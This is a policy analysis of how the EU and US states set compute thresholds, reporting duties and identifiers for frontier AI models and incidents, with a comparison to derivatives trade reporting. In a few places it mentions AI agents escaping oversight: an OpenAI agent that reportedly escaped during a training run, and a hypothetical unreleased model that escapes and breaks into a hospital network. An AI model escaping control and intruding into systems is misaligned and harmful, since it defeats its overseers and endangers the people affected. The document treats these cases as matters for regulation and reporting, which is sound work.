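Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that reliance on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. This is hard to confirm without OpenAI's own training compute totals. A lower threshold would have made little difference, because the breach probably didn't meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

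The EU, where the threshold is already 10^25, is less exposed for now. Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that rules for large developers start at 10^25, and McCandlish expects this to bring in more Claude models. Some of those models presumably fall between 10^25 and the higher threshold, where EU law already presumes systemic risk. McCandlish also expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, although the claim of greater efficiency is also good publicity for Anthropic's engineers.

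### Whether compute is the right criterion

The arguments for using compute to define a large training run are mostly practical. As Epoch AI notes, developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and it is comparable across organisations. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) therefore defends compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve notification and closer study. It argues that the results of that study should determine which safeguards the models need, and that regulators should update the threshold and supplement it with other measures.

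That defence is stronger for the EU than for the American states. If the EU's filter misses a dangerous model, the Commission can still designate it based on its capabilities. The states have no second test, so a model their filter misses is not covered until the legislature amends the law.

A fixed threshold also becomes outdated in two ways. Efficiency gains let developers reach the same capability with less computation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates these gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, which is below even the EU's threshold. Growing budgets also push more models above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the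 end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators must either cope with large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. Anthropic's disclosure, however, is a reason to lower it. Both arguments can be right, because many of the models above the threshold will be ordinary by then, while some of the most capable may be below it.

The training process is changing too. When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI made by training GPT-4o further in reasoning. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and o1 scored 77%, probably for less than 10% more training compute, although o1 also took longer to produce each answer. Every rule in the table counts all training operations equally, even though an operation in reasoning training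 seems to add much more capability than one in pretraining.

**Capability** is the most direct alternative, but it depends heavily on how it is measured. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed basing common safety limits on *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan objects that this misses everything a model learns afterwards. 机器之心 gives the figures, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

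| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would catch GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, since customers don't pay for low loss. Understating a capability score is harder, because the developer must either sell a weaker product or lie. But capability scores are available only after training, and they depend on the tools a model has during the test. They could be used to decide whether an incident is reportable, but they are less useful for notifying an authority of a run that has just begun.

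Measuring **spending** would capture some of what the operation count misses, including failed experiments, reward models and training teacher models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. But costs depend on accounting. A company that designs its own chips can report a much lower figure than one that rents them for the same work, and prices change every year.

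**Using the company as the unit** would avoid most of the counting problems, which is why Epoch AI suggests it. SB 53 already does this in part. All frontier developers must report incidents, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, face its civil penalties for failing to do so. Revenue is easy to audit but a poor guide to danger, since a new laboratory with rich investors may earn nothing while training a very capable model. *Trust but Verify* lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape California's regime for years.

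For incident reports, it would probably be best to keep using compute to identify the companies, but to have any company that has ever crossed the threshold report incidents with all of its general-purpose models. This would cover the smaller Claude models without anyone having to recount their training operations after an accident. SB 53's whistleblower chapter already defines incidents for foundation models of any size, so the legislature has suitable wording. A company that never crossed the threshold would still not have to report, which is a reason to lower the threshold as well or to let an agency designate models by capability. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

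## Which training runs must be reported, and when

The EU and the three US states with frontier AI laws attach duties to models and releases, and do not require a report of each large training run. A developer that has added up its training compute therefore does not necessarily have to send the figure to anyone. A run is a piece of computing work, a model is the network that results from one or more runs, and a release is the point at which a company offers a version of a model to users. A company that does one pretraining run and three fine-tuning runs, then sells the result under two names, has four runs, one model and two releases.

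| Duty | Subject | When it falls due | Where it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a run | Training that a company plans or is carrying out | Before or during training | A US proposal of 2024 that never took effect |
| Notify an authority of a model | A model that has crossed a compute threshold or will cross it | Within two weeks of crossing it or knowing that it will | EU |
| Publish a document | A model on offer to users | At release | EU and the state laws |

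Only a duty to report training runs would reliably reveal those that never lead to a product. Such runs can still cause incidents. According to California's complaint, the OpenAI agent that escaped on 20 September did so during a training run.

### The US attempt to collect reports of runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. In January 2024 the department sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) that would also have required companies to report every quarter.

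| Activity | Trigger | How BIS would collect the information |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | More than 10^26 operations | Quarterly notice |
| Training mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | Separate survey |
| Computing cluster | Network links above 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second | Quarterly notice |

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower, presumably because such models are much smaller than language models and can still be dangerous.

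The cluster trigger fitted the run trigger fairly well. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a maximum of 10^20 operations per second takes 10^26 / (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Such a cluster would need about 100,000 H100s at the chip speed used in the EU's guidelines. BIS could have used the cluster notices to check the run notices, by questioning any company that owned such a cluster but never reported a run.

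The company would have sent its notice by email. A notice due on 15 April would have listed every reportable run or cluster the company planned until 15 October. BIS would then have sent questions about the training, the security of the model's weights and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with no further runs or clusters to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

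Because each quarterly notice covered the next six months, most planned runs would have appeared in two notices. The proposed text did not assign each run a number, so BIS would have had to work out whether a run listed in April and one listed in July were the same.

BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the rule would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. That is about 330 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each for five, which is modest compared with the cost of such a run. Confidentiality was probably the more serious worry, since a list of planned runs would be valuable to any competitor. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it.

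President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finalized the rule. No federal replacement seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the federal government apparently has no regular source of information about planned runs.

### How the EU learns of a model

The current text of the EU's notification procedure, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty also applies to companies outside the EU that are bringing the model to the EU market.

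Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should estimate the total computation for a large training run before it starts, since they allocate computing power in advance. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the two-week notice period begins even though the model does not yet exist. If it is below, the provider must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life. For example, if a provider plans a run of 9 × 10^24 operations and decides on 10 June to add reinforcement learning that will bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25, the notice is due by 24 June, even if the extra training is months away.

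The notice must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider calculated it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers file the notice through EU SEND, the platform they also use to report serious incidents. Using one platform for both should help the AI Office match notices to incident reports.

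**Contesting the classification.** A provider can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. It must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished. The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, so the standard rises as models improve. The Commission regards safeguards as a way to manage the risk, so it does not accept them as proof that a highly capable model is safe.

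Filing an objection does not suspend the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the objection succeeds, the duties end only on the day the provider is notified of the decision. If it fails, the duties have applied since the model met the threshold. A provider therefore gains little by filing a weak objection to buy time. A provider whose objection succeeds must also notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

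The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can then request a reassessment, but only for new reasons and no sooner than six months after the designation. If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model that met the condition, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider.

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one yet. Without a list, outsiders have to guess which models are subject to the Article 55 duty to report incidents. Even a published list might be incomplete for a while, because providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

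Every provider of a general-purpose model, with or without systemic risk, must also publish a summary of the content used to train it, as the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* sets out. This duty has worked poorly so far. Mondaq reports that in August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries and had not taken part in its informal compliance talks. A summary would not reveal an unfinished training run, because it accompanies a model already on the market.

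### What the states require instead

California, New York and Illinois use the 10^26 threshold to decide which companies their laws cover. Starting a training run above that threshold is enough to bring a company under California's SB 53, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes, but the law does not require the company to tell the state about the run.

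New York's law has the same structure. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has ten sections, including ones on transparency, reporting and disclosure by large frontier developers, but none on training runs. According to IRMI, the act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Law firms' summaries of the Illinois act likewise describe incident reports, risk assessments, published documents and audits, but no requirement to report each training run.

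The closest thing to a report on a training run is the summary of catastrophic risk from internal use, which developers normally send every quarter. An earlier version of California's bill would have made these assessments public. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments removed them from the public disclosure requirements, and the Office of Emergency Services now receives confidential summaries. A summary may include a model unknown to the public, but it covers the risks of using models, and a model still in training may not be in use.

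SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, which may be months after the training run ended.

Reporting dates for the same training run can differ by months. For example, a developer makes a firm plan in September 2026 for a run of 2 × 10^26 operations. Training lasts from 1 March to 1 July 2027, staff then use the model internally, and the developer releases it to the public in October. Under the proposed federal rule, BIS would have received notice by 15 October 2026. The European Commission should receive notice within two weeks of the September plan if the model is meant for the EU market. California would probably first learn of the run from a risk summary covering the summer of 2027, about a year after the plan.

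### Three hard cases

Runs, models and releases do not always correspond one to one. In the three cases below, "the threshold" means 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 under the state laws and the federal proposal. The EU column is for a developer that intends to sell the model there.

| Case | EU | State laws | Proposed federal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A run planned at 120% of the threshold stops at 90% | One notice, for a model that was never finished | No report | A planned run in at least one notice |
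| One run above the threshold yields five released models | One notice; one to five public summaries | Up to five transparency reports | One run |
| Three runs at 40% of the threshold each yield one model | One notice | No report of the runs; unclear whether the model is covered | Probably nothing |

In the EU, whether a developer must report an abandoned training run depends on how much training it planned rather than how much it completed. If one developer plans to reach 120% of the threshold, another plans to reach 95%, and both stop at 90%, only the first must notify the Commission, even though both did the same amount of training. Article 52 has no step for withdrawing a notice, so the Commission's record may describe a model that never existed unless the provider or the AI Office follows up. A developer that never meant to market the model could also argue that it has no duty to notify,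 because the Act excludes models used only for research before they reach the market.

Under California's law, starting the run makes the first developer a frontier developer. But the unfinished model has used only 9 × 10^25 operations, so it is probably not a frontier model, in which case incidents involving it would not be reportable. BIS would have known of the plan and could have asked what happened to it. If it had not asked, the next quarterly notice might have shown only that the company had no reportable activities, and BIS could not have told from that whether the run was cancelled or completed.

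A developer can also resume an abandoned run. If it saved the model at 90% of the threshold and later added training worth 15% of the threshold, the total would be 105%. The EU would then require a notice if it had not already received one. California would treat the result as a frontier model but would still not require the developer to report the extra run.

The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, both before and after release, so five fine-tuned versions with different names need only one notice. This is sensible for assessing risks that all five share, but a hospital reporting an accident will know only the name of the product it bought, and somebody then has to connect that name to the notified model.

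Public summaries of training content do not always correspond to individual models. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reports that Google published one summary for a whole family of models, even where the models and their training differed significantly. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models within a family. Counting summaries would therefore understate the number of models Google has.

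In California, the developer might publish five transparency reports, or fewer if it decides that some versions are not substantially modified. It need not disclose in these reports that all five models came from one training run. If investigators later found that contaminated data in that run had made all five models unsafe, they might have to ask the developer which products were affected.

The EU's rule is harder to apply if some of the five are small models distilled from a larger one. The guidelines name distillation as a technique that blurs the boundary between models. A student model with its own large pretraining run could count as a separate model, and would then need a notice only if its own total crossed the threshold.

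**One model from several runs.** A provider can train several networks separately and combine them, for example by averaging their weights. The EU's guidelines require the provider to add up the compute used for all the weights it combines. Three runs of 4 × 10^24 operations each total 1.2 × 10^25, so the provider must notify the Commission, even though no single run would have required it. If the provider doesn't think of combining them until after the third run, the two-week notification period starts when it does.

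The rule is unclear when a provider combines three models whose training runs each exceed the threshold. The provider would already have notified the Commission of all three, since a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run. The guidelines do not specify whether the combined model continues one of them or needs a fourth notice, so the Commission's files could show three or four models when the provider sells only one.

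SB 53 counts the original run and later modifications but does not mention combined weights. If a developer combined the weights from three runs of 4 × 10^25 operations each, it could argue that one was the original run and that combining the weights was a modification that took little compute, for a total just over 4 × 10^25. A regulator could reply that all three runs trained the final weights, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. Only the regulator's total would make the model a frontier model.

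The federal proposal had the widest gap here because its trigger was a single run above 10^26 operations. It defined a training run as "any process by which an AI model learns from data", which BIS might have interpreted broadly enough to cover all three. Read literally, though, the proposal would have let a developer avoid reporting by splitting the work into smaller runs. A duty to report runs would therefore also need the EU's rule of adding up all the computation that contributes to one model.

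## Identifiers for developers, models, runs and incidents

An authority has to establish that separate documents refer to the same thing before it can add up the computation used to develop a model, or connect a notice about a training run to an accident two years later. Names are unreliable for this because companies rename products, reuse code names and trade through subsidiaries, and people filing reports in a hurry write whatever seems clear that day. AI rules still rely mostly on names. Some AI systems and some incident reports get an official number, but training runs do not, and developers largely choose how to refer to their models.

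### What an identifier has to do

An identifier must refer to exactly one thing. Nobody may reuse it, even after the thing is gone, because old reports still contain it. It must stay the same when the thing's name or owner changes, and other people must be able to resolve it, which means looking up what it refers to. A car's chassis number comes close to meeting these conditions, but a number plate does not, because in many countries an owner can move it to another car.

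A single registry can issue all identifiers, or many issuers can assign their own in a shared format. Software security has tried both. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system gives each publicly known software flaw a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for a flaw in the logging library Log4j. Many organisations assign these numbers under central rules. The main advantage is that security advisories, scanning tools and news stories all use the same number for a given flaw.

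The disadvantage is that the system depends on a central organisation. In April 2025 the US government nearly let its contract with MITRE, the nonprofit that operates CVE, run out. CyberScoop reports that a last-minute extension prevented an immediate collapse, and that the scare led others to develop competing systems.

One of these is Global CVE (GCVE), introduced that same month in GCVE's *Global CVE Allocation System Announced* (2025). Each issuer receives its own number, which becomes part of every identifier it assigns. The usual format is "GCVE" followed by the issuer's number, the year and a unique number, according to GCVE's *Recommendations and Best Practices for ID Allocation* (2026). Issuers can also keep their existing schemes. For example, the vulnerability database VulDB is issuer 100, so its entry VDB-305076 becomes GCVE-100-305076, according to its *Global CVE Allocation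 System*. Existing CVE numbers carry over under issuer 0. The system relies on a digitally signed directory of issuers and a set of shared practices, according to Dulaunoy's *GCVE* (2026).

Two GCVE issuers can't produce the same code by accident, because each has its own range. But they can give the same flaw different codes. No central authority has to decide which code to use, and users choose which issuers they trust. The Log4j flaw, for example, could have one valid code under issuer 0 and another under issuer 100, and somebody would have to record that the two are equivalent.

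The AI Incident Database is a single registry. Its editors number incidents in sequence, and each number leads to a public page, so a journalist and a researcher can be sure they mean the same event. This works well for incidents in the news, but an incident reported confidentially to a regulator has no number unless it becomes public.

CVE numbers flaws, each of which may cause hundreds of incidents or none, while the AI Incident Database numbers the incidents themselves. A regulator would want both, because incident numbers would show which reports are duplicates, and flaw numbers would connect separate incidents with the same cause, such as the faulty software library in the example of Alder, Birch and Cedar.

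### The EU's form for high-risk systems

The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), the draft form for Article 73, has more identifiers than any other AI incident form discussed here. It has fields for the system's registration number in the EU database of high-risk systems and for a reference number that the national authority assigns to the incident. The provider also enters the system's trade name, model, catalogue number, serial number, lot number, software version and firmware version.

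Most of these fields suit a physical product, such as an infusion pump. One field refers to the "manufacturer", which suggests that the drafters adapted a form for medical devices. An AI service that runs in a data centre has no lot number. More importantly, "model" in this list apparently means a product model, as with a camera, and the form has no separate field for the general-purpose model that a product is built on. If ten companies built hiring tools on one such model, and after an update it started rejecting older applicants, the authorities would receive ten reports with ten different registration numbers. Only the free-text descriptions could show that the reports involved the same model.

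The incident's reference number is useful, but each authority assigns its own. A provider must report to the authority of each member state where the incident occurred, so an incident in three countries could have three numbers. The form has a field for other authorities that already have a report and the law that required it, but not for the reference numbers those authorities assigned. Adding a field for these numbers would let officials link the reports with almost no extra work.

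The form identifies the company only by its name, address and contact details. It has no field for a legal entity identifier (LEI), the 20-character company code that financial regulators use. An official who receives one report from "Alder AI Ltd" and another from "Alder Technologies" has to find out whether they are the same business.

### The EU's forms for general-purpose models

The Commission's form for general-purpose models has less structure. act legal lists nine items that a provider must supply, including the dates, the harm, the chain of events and "the model involved in the serious incident". A provider could identify the model by a product name, a version number or a code name. None of the nine items is an incident number. act legal also says one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final.

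The updates that the Code of Practice calls for therefore have no common number to link them. The EU SEND platform may well number each submission, but that number would identify a document rather than an incident. Providers may also group similar incidents in one report.

Model identifiers get more attention in the documentation that providers prepare before selling a model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form with a field for "the unique identifier for the model", and gives Llama 3.1-405B as an example. The provider also lists the model's public versions and, where available, supplies evidence of the model's authenticity. It must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market, which should help investigators work out what was on sale at the time of an accident.

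The "unique identifier" is a name that the provider chooses. The Code does not set up a register where anyone could look it up, or a procedure for checking that the provider has not used it before. The AI Office sees the form only if it asks for it. Since the commitment applies when a provider places a model on the market, an unreleased model of the kind involved in the Hugging Face breach may have no form.

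Training runs have no identifier in either set of documents. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* records training time and computation for each model, without separating the runs. The amount of computation would be a crude substitute for an identifier and would often fail. The AI Office can obtain the figure to two significant figures, but national authorities can obtain only its order of magnitude, so they could not use it to distinguish a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 2.4 × 10^25.

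The documentation form's "model dependencies" field covers only parent models that were previously on the market, so it does not always show that several models share a run. If a developer makes five products from a base model that it never releases, the correct entry for all five is "N/A", and the forms would be no better than California's transparency reports at showing which products share a faulty run.

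### California and China

California's SB 53 requires much less. The text on Counsel Stack, a legal database, lists four things that the state's reporting mechanism must include: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. A developer could satisfy this list without naming the model, though the list is a minimum and the state's portal may have more fields.

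The law does not provide for a number linking an amended report to the original, although the Office of Emergency Services could easily assign one. Outsiders will not be able to match the reports themselves. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain incident reports through records requests, and that even the copies for legislators and the governor may be redacted to protect trade secrets. The state's annual summaries, which start in 2027, will contain only anonymised totals.

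China has gone further in numbering the systems that the public uses. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require providers whose services can influence public opinion to file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration within ten working days of launch. They must then display the filing number on their websites and apps. In 2024 the regulator also told providers of generative AI apps to display the name and filing number of the model each app uses. This lets an official trace an app with its own brand to the underlying model, which the EU's high-risk form does not.

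The Chinese number identifies what a provider has filed, which may differ from what was running on a particular day. Two versions of a chatbot may share a number even if only one has a dangerous fault. A model that a company uses only internally would normally have no number, because the filing duty depends on offering a service to the public.

### ETSI's common format

In March 2026, ETSI, a European standards body, published the first two parts of its AI Common Incident Expression (TS 104 158), the closest thing to an international standard for AI incident records. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) defines an "AI common incident expression identifier" as a string of letters and digits that uniquely identifies an AI incident.

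ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out the format of an incident record but includes no field for an incident identifier. Of the record's 30 fields, only the version number resembles an identifier, and it refers to the format rather than the incident. Part 1 sets out a separate record format for directories, databases and specifications. ETSI modelled Part 1 on GCVE and kept its decentralised directory, but left out the numbered issuers that make GCVE's identifiers unique.

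ETSI probably inherited the omission from the OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. Of the 30 fields in ETSI's format, 29 correspond to the OECD's 29 criteria, and the other is the format's version number. The OECD wrote its criteria to help policymakers understand incidents in different countries and sectors. For that purpose, the industry and the kind of harm matter more than a serial number. The European Commission's approach could have the same omission, because the Commission wants it to align with the OECD's.

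Seven of the OECD's criteria are mandatory: the title, the description, the AI system's relationship to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, the severity, and the type of harm. ETSI makes the same seven mandatory, along with the version number. The product's name and version are optional free text, as is the name of the organisation that developed or deployed it, so a valid record can describe a fatal accident without naming the product or the organisation.

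It makes sense to leave these fields optional for bystanders, who may not know which company's model was involved in the incident they are reporting. That reason does not apply to developers reporting on their own models, so a regulator that adopted the format could make the fields mandatory for them and optional for everyone else.

The format also contains drafting errors. Its list of severity levels includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster", the OECD's highest level, even though Part 1 defines the term. The list of AI tasks omits the OECD's "content generation", so there is no obvious category for an image generator used for fraud. A person can write the missing terms in a free-text option, but the machine-readable version does not have that option. That version is also missing several commas, so ordinary software would reject it. These mistakes are easy to fix, but until ETSI fixes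 them, companies that repair the file separately may produce incompatible records.

The table summarises how the main forms and laws identify each of the four things.

| | EU form for high-risk systems | EU forms for general-purpose models | California SB 53 | ETSI format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Name and address | Legal name | Not on the statute's list | Optional free text |
| System or model | Database number for the system; no field for the model underneath | Name chosen by the provider | Not on the statute's list | Optional free text |
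| Training run | None | None | None | None |
| Incident | Number from each national authority | None among the nine items | None in the statute | Defined, but no field |

Sidhu and colleagues propose that the body receiving an initial report assign it an incident number, which the reporter would cite in every later report. Their template also requires the name and version of the model for each system involved. These measures would connect the reports that one company sends to one authority, but would not by themselves connect reports sent to different authorities, since each authority would assign its own number.

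### One breach and two authorities

Suppose a Californian developer called Elm is testing an unreleased model when an agent escapes and breaks into a hospital network in Spain. A patient is injured, and both European and Californian law require a report. Elm and its Irish subsidiary each file an accurate one. The subsidiary tells the AI Office that "an internal research model" entered the network on 3 March. Elm tells California that it lost control of "Kestrel", its code name for the model, on 2 March, because it was still the previous evening in California.

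An analyst who had both reports might suspect that they described one event, but could be wrong, because a large developer may have several internal research models and more than one escape in a week, as the allegations against OpenAI suggest. The identifiers that both reports contain determine what the analyst can establish.

| Shared identifier | What the analyst can establish | What remains unknown |
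|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing for certain | Whether the company, model and event are the same |
| Developer | Elm filed both reports | Whether "Kestrel" is the internal research model |
| Developer and model | Both reports concern Kestrel | Whether it escaped once or twice |
| Incident | Both reports describe one event | Whether Kestrel has caused other incidents |
| Incident, model and run | One event, Kestrel's other incidents, and other models from the same run | The cause, which needs an investigation |

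The Irish subsidiary and its parent are separate legal entities, so each would have its own company code as its developer identifier. The analyst would also need a register showing that the parent owns the subsidiary.

The uncertainty about the number of incidents grows with the number of reports. Suppose Elm files four reports with the European authority and four with the Californian one in a year, and each authority has removed its own duplicates. If the reports share only a developer identifier, the number of incidents could range from four, if every report has a counterpart, to eight, if none does. Suppose the reports also share model identifiers, which show that three of the European reports and one of the Californian ones concern Kestrel and the rest concern a second model. At most one pair can then match for each model, so the range narrows to between six and eight, and only incident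 identifiers would give the exact number.

The authorities could do this without exchanging whole reports. That matters because SB 53 lists the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of the state's reports, but not foreign authorities. The first authority to hear of the incident could issue its number, and Elm could cite that number when reporting to the other. This would work only if Elm recognised that both reports concerned the same event and was willing to admit it. CSET recommends an independent investigative agency to establish facts that reporters can't or won't supply.

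### Why models are hard to identify

Assigning a number to a company is fairly easy because company registers already establish what counts as one company, but nobody has settled what counts as one model. A provider can change a model's weights, standing instructions or safety filters without changing the product's name. If a hospital reports in June that a product gave dangerous advice in April, engineers may test a different model from the one that gave the advice.

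A product may also contain several models. An assistant might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, and use another model to check the answers, while the user sees only one name. Repeated fields, as in the template from Sidhu and colleagues, can record all of these models, but only if the reporter knows about them.

Unreleased models are even harder to identify. A name like "Kestrel" might refer to one saved copy, the whole training run or a family of related models, and outsiders have no product page or release date to help them tell which.

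A secure hash of the model's weights would solve some of these problems. A *secure hash* is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single parameter produces a completely different code, and two different files will practically never share one. The hash stays the same when the developer renames the model, requires no registry, and is available for unreleased models. Elm could have put the same hash in both reports without revealing anything useful about the weights, and the analyst would have known that Kestrel was the internal research model.

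The EU's documentation form already mentions a secure hash as evidence of authenticity for models that the provider distributes as files, and suggests a web address for models that run as online services. The web address is a much weaker identifier because it can stay the same when the provider replaces the model behind it. The form also reserves this evidence for authorities, so a company that builds a product on the model would not receive the hash through the form and could not include it in an incident report.

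Hashes are also too precise to use alone. Converting a model to a more compact number format changes the hash, although the model behaves almost identically. The weights change with every training update, so an agent that is loose for two hours of a training run may have many different hashes in that time. A hash of the weights also does not cover the instructions, tools and filters that help determine what an agent does, so an accident caused by a badly written instruction would be reported under the same hash as thousands of harmless uses.

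Nesting the identifiers, as GCVE does with its issuers, would probably work better. Each developer would have a number, each of its models a number under that, and each version a further number with a hash attached. The developer could issue the model and version numbers itself, since it is the first to know that a new version exists. The EU treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, which would be a reasonable definition for the model level, and the run could have a number too. Regulators would still have to decide how large a change makes a new version. Counting every small adjustment would create so many numbers that few reporters would use them correctly, but unannounced updates would go unrecorded if only major releases counted.

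Sometimes investigators have only a model's output, such as a fake image or malicious code. A watermark, a hidden signal that the model embeds in what it generates, may then indicate where the output came from. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft and Nvidia explicitly described ways to trace outputs after they leave the company's service.

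These identifiers depend on records made at the time. Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers log the model version and configuration while a system is running. Without these logs, a developer may be unable to determine which version caused an accident, even if every version has a number.

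## What derivatives reporting shows about common identifiers

Regulators of financial derivatives have introduced shared codes for the companies, transactions and products in their reporting regimes, which AI regulators have not done. The codes came only after firms had been filing reports for years, and the EU's regulator has published figures on what changed.

### Why regulators wanted the data

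A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a share price or the chance that a company defaults on its debts. A trade repository is a firm that collects reports of these contracts and passes them to regulators.

Some derivatives trade on exchanges, but banks agree many others privately, or "over the counter". Before 2009, regulators had no list of these private contracts. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008, regulators did not know who had promised to pay out if Lehman defaulted, or how much. They had similarly little information when deciding whether to support the insurer AIG (Abad, Aldasoro and colleagues, 2016, *Shedding light on dark markets*).

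In September 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, agreed in Pittsburgh that firms should report all over-the-counter derivatives to trade repositories. They also wanted standardised contracts to be traded on exchanges or electronic platforms and to go through clearing houses, which stand between the two parties to a trade and guarantee payment to each (Hamilton, 2009, *G-20 Calls for Broad Financial Regulatory Reform*). By June 2016, 19 of the 24 jurisdictions in the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules internationally, had reporting requirements in force.

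### Reporting before the standards were ready

American firms began reporting swaps, derivatives in which two parties exchange payments, at the start of 2013. The reports went through repositories to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US regulator of swaps. On 19 March that year, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said in a speech that staff "currently cannot find the London Whale" in the files (Route Fifty, 2013). The London Whale was the nickname of a JPMorgan trader whose bets on credit derivatives had lost the bank $6.2 billion, and staff who couldn't find that position were unlikely to spot a similar one.

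The CFTC had told firms what to report without specifying the data format, so the repositories received incompatible files. The rules also required more than a thousand fields for each swap, and O'Malia said that none of the agency's programs could load the data without crashing, according to Finextra's *CFTC computers crashing under weight of new swaps data*.

The Whale was an imperfect test of swap reporting because, as the CFTC later pointed out, the trader had built the position, which exceeded $150 billion, before the agency began to receive swap data. Some of the trades may therefore have been missing from the data, rather than present but hard to find because of their format. But more than a year after reporting began, O'Malia said that the CFTC still could not use the repositories' data to measure risk, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform "Basic" Analysis of Swap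 Data*. *Solving the Big Problem with Big Data* (Hyde, 2014) describes how CFTC staff had to visit each repository's website, enter search terms and scroll through the columns by hand.

The EU began mandatory derivatives reporting in February 2014 under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR). EMIR required both parties to report each trade and let them choose between several repositories, whose reports differed in number, content and structure. Abad and colleagues, working with the European Systemic Risk Board, examined the largest repository's list of open interest rate derivatives on one day in November 2015. They had to remove a third of its 6,077,028 reports before analysing the data.

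| Reason for removal | Reports removed |
|---|---|
| No current valuation | 1,253,677 |
| Second report of a trade already on the list | 352,469 |
| At least one company without an LEI | 194,216 |
| Two reports of one trade that contradicted each other | 157,956 |
| Implausibly large or small amount | 35,120 |
| No record of which side of the trade the company took | 17,424 |
| Total | 2,010,862 |

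Only about 35% of the removals were related to identifiers (duplicates, contradictions and companies without codes). The largest group was reports without a valuation. A large fraction of those described contracts that had ended but that firms still listed as open, an error that better identifiers would not have fixed.

About 18% of the reports that shared a trade code with another report disagreed with it about the amount, the companies, the end date or whether the trade was between companies in the same group, assuming the team removed both reports of each contradictory pair.

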